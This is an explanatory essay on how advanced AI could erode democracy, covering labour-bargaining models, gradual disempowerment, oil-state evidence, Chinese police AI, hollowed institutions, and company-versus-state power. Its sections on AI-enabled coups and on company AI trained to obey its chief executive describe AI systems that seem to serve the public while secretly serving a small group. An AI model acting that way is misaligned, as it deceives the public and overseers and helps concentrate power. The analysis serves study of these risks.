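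The last equation adds human and machine labour together, so it assumes that either can do the other's job. If a country has 100 units of human labour and no machine labour, a general strike removes all its labour. If it also has 900 units of machine labour, the same strike removes a tenth. Korinek assumes that robots able to do any physical job will arrive soon after AGI. Without them, nurses and electricians could still shut down a country by striking.

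However, people gain from their rulers' dependence on them only if they can also leave, organise or refuse to cooperate. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe. English peasants gradually won higher wages and an end to serfdom, but over the next few centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants more tightly to the land.

### When does an elite share power?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave this bargain its best-known mathematical form, in a 2000 article on why Western elites extended the vote and a 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. In their account, a rich elite rules a poorer majority that is occasionally organised enough to revolt. The elite can repress the revolt, promise to share some money, or extend the vote. Extending the vote is more credible than a promise, which the elite may break once the threat of revolt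 has passed, because it lets the majority set taxes in later years too.

A simplified version of the model needs five quantities, the first three measured out of a total income of 100:

- θ is the elite's income;
- μ is the income that a revolt would destroy;
- T is what a democratic majority would tax away from the elite and share out;
- p is the chance that an unelected elite keeps a promise to pay T;
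- κ is the fraction of its income that the elite loses by repressing.

Citizens currently have 100 − θ, and after a revolt they would have 100 − μ. They gain from revolting if θ > μ, that is, if they would seize more than they wreck. The elite shares power when

pT < θ − μ ≤ T < κθ

Read from left to right, this means that a promise alone would not prevent a revolt, that democracy would, and that democracy costs the elite less than repression. Suppose the elite has 60, a revolt would destroy 40, democratic taxes would take 30, promises hold half the time and repression costs 60% of the elite's income. The condition becomes 15 < 20 ≤ 30 < 36, so the elite accepts democracy and gives up 30 rather than lose 36 to repression.

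Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not include AI, but splitting the cost of repression into two parts shows where AI would matter. Of the total cost of 36, for example, 15 might go on soldiers, police and informers, and the other 21 might be output lost while workers strike or sit in prison.

| | Police and army | Lost output | Cost of repression | Cost of democracy | Cheaper for the elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
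| Without AI | 15 | 21 | 36 | 30 | Democracy |
| Machines do most of the work | 15 | 3 | 18 | 30 | Repression |
| Machines do the policing | 3 | 21 | 24 | 30 | Repression |
| Machines do both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 30 | Repression |

With these numbers, either change alone is enough. A purely selfish elite would pay no more for calm than repression would cost, so the citizens' bargaining power falls from 36 to 6.

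Citizens would also be angrier. If automation cuts wages until the elite has 90 of the 100, citizens would gain 50 from a revolt instead of 20. The model still predicts repression, but only because it assumes that repression always works. A ruler who doubts this has a reason to share some of the gains.

Citizens of today's democracies already have the vote, so an elite would have to take it back. In the 2006 book, an elite does this through a coup if the coup costs less than the taxes it would avoid, and AI could make coups cheaper too. But fear may not be the main reason elites accepted democracy. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that much of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would push politicians to spend on public goods such as clean water instead of on favours. If they are right, cheap repression would remove only one of the reasons elites have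 to accept democracy.

### How the losses reinforce one another

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to the economy, culture and the state, without assuming that anyone plots to seize power. They distinguish the influence people exercise deliberately, by voting or boycotting, from the influence they have because these systems need them to function. They argue that the second kind may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

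AI could make rulers less dependent on citizens for revenue, security and the running of the legal system. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Automated security forces would be unable to refuse an order, and AI surveillance may let a government stop protests before they grow. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret may become too complicated for people to use without AI.

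Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace officials with AI. Rival states are automating, machines cost less than officials, and AI systems, if their makers can control them, take no bribes and build no power base. For a long time the result could look like good government, with less crime and better services. Kulveit and colleagues call this stage relative disempowerment, in which people live well and still vote, but their votes have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic freedoms.

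A healthy part of society might rescue a failing one. For example, a democratic state could tax the owners of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a rescue shifts the burden to the healthy part.

1. Companies replace staff because their competitors do. Wages, which have made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, start to shrink as a share of it.
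2. The same companies use their profits to lobby against limits on automation and to shape public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did for decades to protect its sales.
3. Voters ask the state to make up for their lost wages. It taxes AI profits and pays a basic income, so citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue.
4. People get more of their news, advice and company from AI systems, which makes it harder for them to organise. If they ask the state to regulate this, it gains power over what they hear.

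At each step people make up for a power they have lost by using one they still have, and they become more dependent. Unlike in the composite story, nobody has to own the system at the end. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems may come to make the important decisions themselves, in which case the elite would lose its power along with everyone else.

### Three accounts with human winners

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect capital and control over AI to matter far more than people, which would keep today's powerful actors in place permanently. In their account, companies first hire fewer juniors, then lay off staff from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards, until a few companies have no employees, a stage they call their most speculative. In their example, set in 2030, an AI system does a junior's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the junior costs. States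 and companies that can buy work at such prices lose their reason to invest in ordinary people.

In "AI's Economic Peril", a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, Stephanie Bell and Anton Korinek made a more modest case that applies even if AI replaces only some workers. In their account, those workers lose income and bargaining power while the rich gain political influence. Policy then does less to spread the gains from AI, which makes the inequality worse. Democracy is weaker as a result, but a determined majority could still reverse the trend.

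Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, in which governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to beat China, and back them with public money. This support lets the companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. Customers who have dismissed their staff and reorganised around AI must then accept whatever price the AI companies set. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it could swallow much of the world economy.

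Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone can run would weaken this process but would not save democracy, because the rich could still stop needing everyone else. For example, a family that owns a car factory today employs workers, sells cars, and pays tax on both. With advanced robots, it could convert the factory to make machines that farm its land and run its household, leaving no wages or sales to tax. He observes that even feudal lords needed stewards, clerks and blacksmiths.

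But if AI and robots were cheap for everyone, other families could also use them to grow food and build houses, provided they had land and energy. Carvalho's argument therefore still depends on concentrated ownership, though of land and machines rather than AI companies. The accounts also disagree about competition. Breaking up the leading AI companies would help against a black hole, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition forces companies to replace people.

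### Do oil states show what would happen?

Drago and Laine took their title from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals do worse because of those resources. In *The Intelligence Curse*, a shorter essay that preceded the series, Drago likened AGI to coal and oil because only very wealthy actors can develop it and few will control it. The argument that rulers will stop depending on citizens relies on the version of the curse in which rulers who live on oil money don't have to answer to taxpayers. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* discusses a different version, in which resource wealth slows growth and lowers incomes in the long run.

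In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published an influential study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, spend heavily and pay for its police.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that relying on oil or minerals makes countries less democratic. They argued that comparing countries with one another can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark, for example, differ in much more than oil. They instead followed each country over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on these resources. If anything, they found the opposite.

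Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that oil's effect on democracy changed during this long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and Andersen and Ross found that oil had been an obstacle to democracy since. On their reading, oil money can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if it reaches him. A rich AI company could likewise free its host government from taxpayers only if the government owned the company or could tax it. Otherwise, the government may end up depending on the company.

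Norway discovered its first big oil field in 1969, more than fifty years after it had given all adults the vote. It put its oil revenue into a public fund, limited how much governments could spend from it, and kept taxing wages heavily. This supports the view that strong institutions can withstand sudden wealth if they are established first. But Norway still needed people to teach, nurse, police and do most other work, so the case doesn't show that institutions would survive if machines did those jobs too.

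The comparison with oil states is limited because oil replaces taxpayers but not workers, soldiers or officials. Some oil-rich rulers also provide for their people. Kuwait and Qatar give citizens free health care and secure public jobs, but little power to change who rules. AI owners who did the same would be the kind masters Pettit warned about.

### Evidence from Chinese police contracts

The oil studies concern taxes. The best evidence on how easily rulers can repress citizens comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China. The researchers used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which public security agencies, mostly police, bought from facial-recognition companies.

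They asked whether a prefecture, a district below the province, buys more of this technology after unrest:

purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls

The prefecture effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a permanently restless city, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect all of China at once. β was about 0.20, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in incidents went with a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in contracts. By the study's summary figures, 18 more incidents in a quarter went with roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

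Unrest and purchases might both rise for some other reason, such as a local boom. The team therefore looked at unrest caused by the weather, since rain or thunder affects whether people turn out when protests are happening elsewhere in China that day. This raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38. The larger figure depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data, and the median estimate across 100 divisions was 0.24. The link looks solid, but its exact size is uncertain.

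Places with more unrest buy more of the technology, so simply comparing places with and without it would not show whether it reduces protest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how much unrest followed weather that usually brings people onto the streets. Such weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already accumulated more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks made no such difference.

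Police agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer new staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small measured example of a state needing fewer people to keep order. Two years after their first contract with a police agency in an area with unrest, the companies that supplied it had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers, so spending on repression helped to pay for better AI.

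Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their measure counts unrest that reached the news, so they can't show whether people became more content or only more careful. People also still monitored the screens. Rulers still need their elites, too. According to an article in Fortune (2026), Mexico's presidents cracked down on an opposition they had long tolerated in order to compensate their own party's elite for reforms that threatened its influence. A ruler with automated police would still have to satisfy whoever maintains and commands them.

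### Would citizens really lose?

In the dependence argument, political power comes from economic usefulness, but pensioners are a large exception. They do little paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Carvalho himself reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000 because public pensions became more generous, and he thinks no politician could now abolish those pensions. If most people lived on public payments, they would form an even larger bloc of voters.

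Pensioners, however, have working children, and workers hope to retire, so cutting pensions would anger people whose labour the state still needs. Voters' decisions also take effect only if officials and judges carry them out. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a reply to Drago and Laine, expresses doubt that parliaments will hold up and proposes standing citizens' assemblies, with members chosen from the public by lottery. An assembly might resist lobbying better than a parliament, but it would still depend on others to carry out its decisions.

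Another answer is to give everyone a share in the machines, so that people have an income without wages. Alaska offers a small precedent, having paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. His successor won the next election promising to restore it. This suggests that shared ownership is worth most to people who can still vote governments out, so it cannot easily replace that power.

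Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards disaster with almost no opposition. He argues that all the feedback in their account makes matters worse, even though people have often organised against new technologies or changed how they used them. People also react to what they expect, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause a political upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", well before AI replaces most workers.

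This is a real gap, though Kulveit and colleagues do explain why resistance might fail, and Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed. A backlash could also lead voters to support a leader who promises control over AI and then keeps that control for himself. Timing matters a lot, because protesters have more leverage while they can still shut down services such as trains.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that useful inventions spread slowly because organisations have to change around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into jobs that involve supervising AI. METR's finding that the best models can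 do a week's work comes from tests and doesn't measure how many employers have reorganised around AI, so it doesn't refute their argument.

Slow adoption is a stronger objection to Drago and Laine, who thought AGI might arrive within a few years, than to Kulveit and colleagues, who assume gradual progress from the start. Korinek's last equation gives a rough idea of how much delay it would cause. Suppose a country has 100 units of human labour and 10 of machine labour, and the machine labour doubles every four years. A general strike would remove 91% of all labour at the beginning, 71% after eight years, 38% after sixteen and 14% after twenty-four. If machine labour doubles every eight years instead, the share takes forty-eight years to fall to 14%.

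Some workers would probably keep their leverage longer than others. A few thousand technicians who keep the data centres and power stations running might be able to stop the country long after a strike by millions of office workers had lost its effect. A government could afford to pay those technicians very well, and would then have little reason to bargain with anyone else.

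## How could elections, parliaments and courts survive in form but lose their power?

A government that no longer needs to bargain with its citizens would gain little by closing parliament or cancelling elections. Elections make a ruler appear to have consent and make it easier for foreign governments to deal with him. Political scientists call a country an electoral autocracy when several parties compete for votes but the rulers have made it very hard for themselves to lose. About 3.8 billion people, nearly half of humanity, lived in such countries in 2025, according to figures from the University of Gothenburg's Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project cited by Re: Russia, a political analysis website.

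In the composite country of thirty million, parliament and the courts lost their power because they could no longer do their work, although no law about them had changed. Nobody jailed opponents or censored newspapers, the visible methods that electoral autocrats usually use.

### What each institution needs

To stop a government from doing something, an institution needs information about what the government is doing, time to react, staff who can refuse to take part, and a way to enforce its decisions. Whoever owns the AI systems that the whole state runs on can come to control all four.

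Elections need voters who know what they are voting on and officials who can run the vote fairly. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) call AI's effects on what citizens know "epistemic" and its effects on the machinery of voting "material". When researchers asked leading AI models practical questions about voting in the United States, more than half the answers were inaccurate. In Georgia, at least one county approved EagleAI, a program that activists can also use to challenge voters' registrations in bulk. If activists file thousands of challenges just before a deadline, officials have no time to check them. However, Summerfield and colleagues found little evidence that faked videos had changed any election result. Chatbots that can look up current rules online should also be more accurate than those of 2024.

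Elections can also lose their power when votes are counted honestly. Voters in the composite country replaced their ministers but got the same policy, because the contract and the formula stayed in place.

A parliament has to understand a bill before it can object to it. In November 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed what Summerfield and colleagues describe as the first law written entirely by a language model. The councillors learned only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. That law, about stolen water meters, did no harm, but a ministry using a language model could send a committee a thousand pages on Monday for a vote on Thursday. The committee could ask an AI system to read them, but if only one company's system is good enough, the same system would be writing and reviewing the bill. Parliament's strongest power is to refuse funding, but once every hospital depends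 on the same AI contract, cutting off the money would close the hospitals. The companies in "Silicon Blackmail" similarly get their way by threatening to withdraw services.

Governments also depend on officials who can refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official obeyed, but the resignations caused an outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. An AI system could refuse illegal orders too, but its owner decides which orders it refuses, and it can't cause a scandal by resigning. Replacing officials with software also leaves reporters with fewer sources, and many of the best stories about governments begin with an insider who is willing to talk.

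To review a decision, a judge needs a record of how officials reached it. Courts have no money or soldiers, so they also depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Summerfield and colleagues call AI's effects on principles such as accountability "foundational", and warn that responsibility becomes unclear when nobody can tell whether a person or a machine made the final decision. An airline has already tried to exploit this by claiming that its chatbot was a legal entity responsible for the wrong advice it had given a customer. A Canadian tribunal rejected the claim and made the airline pay.

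### One benefits rule, from parliament to the courts

Suppose the parliament of the composite country decides that a disabled person who "needs substantial help at home" will get money for a carer.

1. Members of parliament leave the word "substantial" open, because they expect caseworkers to use their judgement.
2. The ministry no longer has caseworkers. The company's engineers turn the phrase into a score from 0 to 100, which a machine-learning model predicts from medical records, purchases and past decisions. Everyone with a score of 60 or more gets the money.
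3. The following spring, the cabinet gives economic growth more weight in its formula. To save money, the system raises the threshold to 64. Nobody announces this, since the law hasn't changed.
4. A woman with a score of 62 loses her carer. A letter tells her that her needs no longer meet the standard.
5. She appeals, and the judge asks for reasons. The system writes a clear paragraph about signs that she has become more independent. The judge can't tell whether it describes the real calculation. The company won't disclose the model because it is a trade secret, and reading its billions of numbers wouldn't help much anyway.
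6. The judge orders the ministry to reconsider. It runs her case through the same system and gets 62 again.

The woman lost her carer because the minimum score for the benefit rose from 60 to 64. Parliament passed a law and a judge heard a case, but neither had any part in that change. If 400,000 people receive the benefit and 5% of them score between 60 and 63, 20,000 lose it. Each appeal concerns one person, so a judge may never see the pattern.

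The limits of software already affect whom the American tax agency audits. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an agency program that automatically opens and processes audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers. The program targets these claims because the tax returns are simple enough for its rules.

A government can also keep applying a rule after a tribunal has understood it and found it unlawful. From 2015 an Australian scheme, later known as Robodebt, looked for overpaid benefits by averaging people's yearly income. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second seemed to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which he had rightly claimed benefits. In 2017 a member of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that debts worked out this way had no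 legal basis. The government didn't appeal, so the rulings helped only the people who had brought the cases. The scheme continued for another two years, until the government conceded a case in the Federal Court.

Courts have one good response to a system they can't understand, which is to forbid it. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit fraud, partly because the state wouldn't reveal how it calculated anyone's risk. Dutch ministries could manage without SyRI, but a judge in the composite country who forbade the opaque system would shut down the benefits agency.

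### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues see danger both in a state that nobody can check and in one that is too weak. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from a 2019 book by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, which argues that people are free only where state and society are about equally strong. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" and suppresses society. One that is too weak is an "absent Leviathan", unable to keep order or protect anyone's rights. (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) The corridor is narrow because state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology may help one more than the other.

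Bullock and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs as well as the best tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. It could push a country towards despotism by making laws easier to enforce. Their example is Tesla's driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty junctions. People often do this, and the police mostly let them. But the American road safety regulator could see that the software did it, and Tesla had to recall it in 2022. Many laws are bearable only because officials use discretion in enforcing them. A machine that punished every breach would make these laws much harsher, though it might also lead parliaments to repeal the bad ones.

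Discretion also moves from the officials who meet citizens to whoever designs the software, as with the threshold of 64. Scholars describe this as a shift from street-level bureaucracy, in which officials judge each case, to system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles the cases and hardly any such officials remain. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make system-level agencies more common. They think very few people will end up in control unless somebody deliberately builds in ways for others to take part, and they consider such control incompatible with a free society.

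A country leaves the corridor on the other side, where the state is too weak, if citizens, companies and criminals adopt AGI faster than the government does. They could hide money in structures that tax inspectors can't untangle, or create false identities, and people would lose faith in a state that couldn't keep up.

The corridor model includes only the state and society, and a company that runs the state's systems doesn't fit neatly into either. In the composite country, the benefits ministry is both powerless against the company and overbearing towards the woman who lost her carer, so making the state stronger or weaker would not solve the problem. Bullock and colleagues also offer no way to measure how close a country is to either edge of the corridor, so the model is better for classifying dangers than for predicting them.

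### Who agreed to build it?

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) ask whether companies may try to build AGI at all without the public's consent. They define AGI as a system that can do any mental task at least as well as the median person. Such a system could change everyone's life more than any earlier invention, so they argue that in a democracy the people should decide whether to build it, at least through their representatives. At present a few people at a few companies are making that decision, which is undemocratic however careful they are about safety.

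Lazar and Pascal think that asking the public for comments doesn't solve the problem, because the company still chooses the questions and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will expect returns. The only reliably democratic route they see would combine a public decision with close oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the private ones.

One could object that nobody voted on electricity or the internet, and that elected parliaments could have stopped the AI companies but chose not to. Lazar and Pascal could reply that failing to act isn't the same as choosing, and they point out that societies did hold back human cloning. A harder question is which public has to agree. If one democracy refuses AGI and companies elsewhere keep building it, its citizens will live with AGI anyway and have no say over it.

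Even a public that had agreed to AGI could drift into letting it rule. If AGI is better at governing than officials are, people will be tempted to let it carry out the rules, then choose which problems to work on, and finally set society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal call this an "absent-minded walk down a political primrose path". Keeping a person nominally in charge would not help much, because long experience with automation suggests that people who only watch a machine fail to step in when they should. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey rejected rule by AI, but this gradual handover would happen without anyone consulting them.

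### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might take power quickly once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber attack. Coups have always needed many helpers, who can refuse to take part. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

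Davidson and colleagues name three things that would raise the risk of a coup using AI. AI systems that obey a single leader could replace soldiers and officials. AI systems could appear to serve the public while secretly serving someone else. And a few people could have access to abilities that nobody else can match. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that even established democracies would be at risk. No such coup has happened. The argument assumes that governments and armed forces will hand work to these systems without good checks, which competition between countries might well lead them to do.

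After a coup, people know what they have lost and whom to blame, even if they can do nothing about it. Slow erosion is harder to notice because each step has a lawful and often sensible reason, but it also gives parliament years in which it could change course. Erosion can begin with much weaker technology, and it could make a coup easier. A government that replaces its officials and soldiers with AI to save money removes people who might have refused to join a coup, even if nobody was planning one. A ruler who takes power in a coup may well keep parliament open.

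### How far democracy has already declined

Democracy has been declining for years, and AI explains little of the decline. V-Dem rates countries by combining the judgements of thousands of scholars and other experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. 44 countries were becoming less democratic, compared with 12 in 2005. Only 7% of people live in liberal democracies, which have fair elections as well as courts and legislatures that effectively limit the government.

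If every country counts equally, the index has fallen by 10% since its peak in 2012 and is back to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30% since its peak in 2003 and is back to its 1978 level. Both peaks came long before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The methods are also old. Of the 44 governments, 32 censored the media and 30 repressed civil society.

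The United States may be the clearest recent case of a legislature losing power while elections continue. Nord and colleagues' rating of the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in over 100 years, while their ratings for elections held steady. V-Dem's Staffan Lindberg blames an administration that undercuts checks and balances, politicises the civil service and intimidates judges, according to IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. None of that requires AI, so a legislature can lose much of its power within a year even if its members do not use AI to write their speeches or read their bills.

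Expert ratings of democracy can partly reflect the experts' mood. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often governing parties lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade. However, their data ended before 2025.

### What governments have really handed to AI

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that helped people use the state's online portal. He promised it would help clean up public contracts. A year later it still had no working role in awarding them. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Prosecutors were also investigating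 the agency that built Diella on suspicion that its managers had rigged tenders for bribes, though there was no sign that anyone had used Diella to do it.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the decrees behind the appointment. The court refused on 8 October 2026, largely on procedural grounds. In the reasons it published a month later, however, it said that Diella is a platform and holds no office, and that no technology may transfer or replace the powers the constitution and the law give to officials, Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports. Whoever holds the legal power also remains accountable for what the system does, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026). *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale*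 (2026) records that two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down.

Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement. He now promises that anyone with doubts will be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went further in April 2026, when its cabinet set a target of moving half of federal sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*. A month later the government introduced its first agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, as The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026) reports. An AI adviser to the cabinet followed in September, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet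 adviser as new government season begins* (2026).

The UAE's system for drafting laws is due to launch next year, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), from 20 November. It is expected to speed up drafting by up to 70%, with specialists reviewing the drafts. The UAE has no elected parliament that can block a law, so the system takes no power away from one. In a democracy, the speed alone would matter, because a ministry that needed 70% less time for each bill could write more than three times as many with the same staff, while parliament would have no more time to read them.

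A UAE justice official said in September that AI alone may not decide anything that affects an individual, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches ethics code for use of AI in legal processes* (2026). Tax audits will test that principle, because an AI agent that selects people to audit affects them well before any official signs a decision.

The American government's 2023 inventory listed over 1,000 uses of AI, from forecasting crop yields to sorting public comments. Bullock and colleagues found that most of them produced data or supported officials' decisions, and that none was an agent that could complete varied and complex tasks on its own. Agents have improved so much since 2023 that the inventory is a weak guide to late 2026.

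| System | What it decides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Nothing about tenders so far | Portal assistant; procurement role in development |
| Gjoni, Albania | Nothing yet | Announced in November 2026 |
| AI agents, UAE | Part of the work in audits, procurement and support; how much they decide alone is unclear | First agents introduced in May 2026 |
| Cabinet adviser, UAE | Nothing formally; it advises ministers | Unveiled in September 2026 |
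| Lawmaking system, UAE | Nothing yet; specialists will review its drafts | Due in 2027 |
| Tax-credit audit software, US | Which claims to audit, by fixed rules | In use when Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2025 |

### When AI helps those who check the government

AI can save time for courts, which often lack it. Brazil has used it since 2018 to classify legal appeals, which spares judges a lot of work while leaving the decisions to them, according to a consultant quoted in Khaleej Times.

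Parliaments may have more to gain, because they start with so few staff. Suppose a ministry has 2,000 analysts and the committee that supervises it has five, a ratio of 400 to one. If each side gets an AI system that does the work of 100 analysts, the ministry has the equivalent of 2,100 and the committee 105, and the ratio falls to 20 to one. If AI instead makes every analyst ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 400 to one. A ministry with a larger budget can also rent more AI. Parliament's gain therefore depends on AI that works without much human help, and on a budget large enough to pay for it.

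Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI might also carry out a parliament's instructions more faithfully than officials who have aims of their own, and help auditors follow public spending as it happens. It can explain citizens' rights to them and guide them through official procedures. It may even improve how citizens argue with one another. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model suggested more polite wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and those conversations left people with more respect for their opponents' right to disagree.

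The woman who lost her carer could use an AI system to write her appeal. If thousands of claimants pooled their letters and scores, the system could also find that everyone who scored between 60 and 63 had lost the benefit, which would reveal the new threshold without the company's help. They would need a system that the company didn't control.

Somebody would still have to act on any findings. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which an AI model picked out fraudulent firms for a tax department. Inspections confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

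## Does it matter whether a company or a state gains control, and what does their rivalry do?

When an inspector finds that an AI owner has broken the law, who can make the owner stop depends on whether it is a company or a state. A government can send police into a company's data centre, but a company has no similar power over a ministry. Companies and states also differ in what they still need from ordinary people. Most of the scenarios fit one of four cases.

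| AI owner | Who can remove the owner | What the owner wants from the public | Force it commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of a company ahead of its government | The board and shareholders, or a state that is still stronger | Customers, data and light regulation | None at first; later perhaps cyberattacks and new weapons |
| A democratic government that takes over AGI development | Voters, the legislature and the courts, while they still work | Votes, and taxes while people earn wages | Army, police and intelligence services |
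| An alliance of government and company leaders | Voters can replace only the politicians | Votes for one side, customers for the other | State forces that run on the company's systems |
| An autocrat whose country leads in AI | Generals, party leaders or a revolt | Obedience, and work while he needs it | Army and police that already watch the population |

### A company ahead of its government

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects that people will need AI to defend against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who drive cars. They will need it to repair the software flaws that other AI finds, detect fraud, filter propaganda and stop armed drones. Several companies now sell systems of similar quality, and the leaders are within a few months of one another, so a government that distrusts one company's AI can check it with another's.

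Cotra fears that this balance will end if AI speeds up AI research, because the same lead in months would then become a much larger lead in ability. If, for illustration, ability doubles every year, a company three months ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its closest rival. If ability doubles every month, the company is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every two weeks, about ninety times. No rival's system could then protect anyone against the leader's. Police and armed forces would have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI, and if the company had trained it to put the chief executive's orders first, the state would in effect employ double agents. The company might also keep its best system for itself and use it to design weapons that could threaten the American military.

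A board has the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, but that power may not work in practice. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders can't remove him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The staff could reverse the board's decision because the company couldn't run without them, and they could have used the same power against Altman. They would lose that power if AI did most of the company's work.

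*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research institute that studies advanced AI, argues that a company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government or a group of governments. The company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize it once the danger is clear.

Cotra and Forethought could both be right, depending on how fast AI improves. If a government needs four months to notice the danger, agree on a response and act, a company whose AI doubles in ability every month will be sixteen times as capable by then. If ability doubles yearly, a four-month delay matters little. Governments also have some control over the supply of hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, so an AI company can't expand on its own. But cutting off new chips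 would not disable the ones the company already has.

Cotra suggests two rules. Companies would have to offer every model they use internally for sale to outsiders, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop anyone from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify both. The first rule would prevent a secret lead, but it would also make dangerous abilities available to anyone who could pay. The second gives little protection against a government that controls the legislature, because that government can change the law the models obey.

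### The company that ruled India

*AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, the Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column by Mukunda, compares today's AI companies with the British East India Company, which was founded in 1600 and came to govern an empire. The company minted coins, collected taxes and ran courts. Its army of about 260,000 men was roughly twice the size of Britain's, and its soldiers swore loyalty to it. In 1765 it won the right to tax Bengal, and it raised those taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps ten million.

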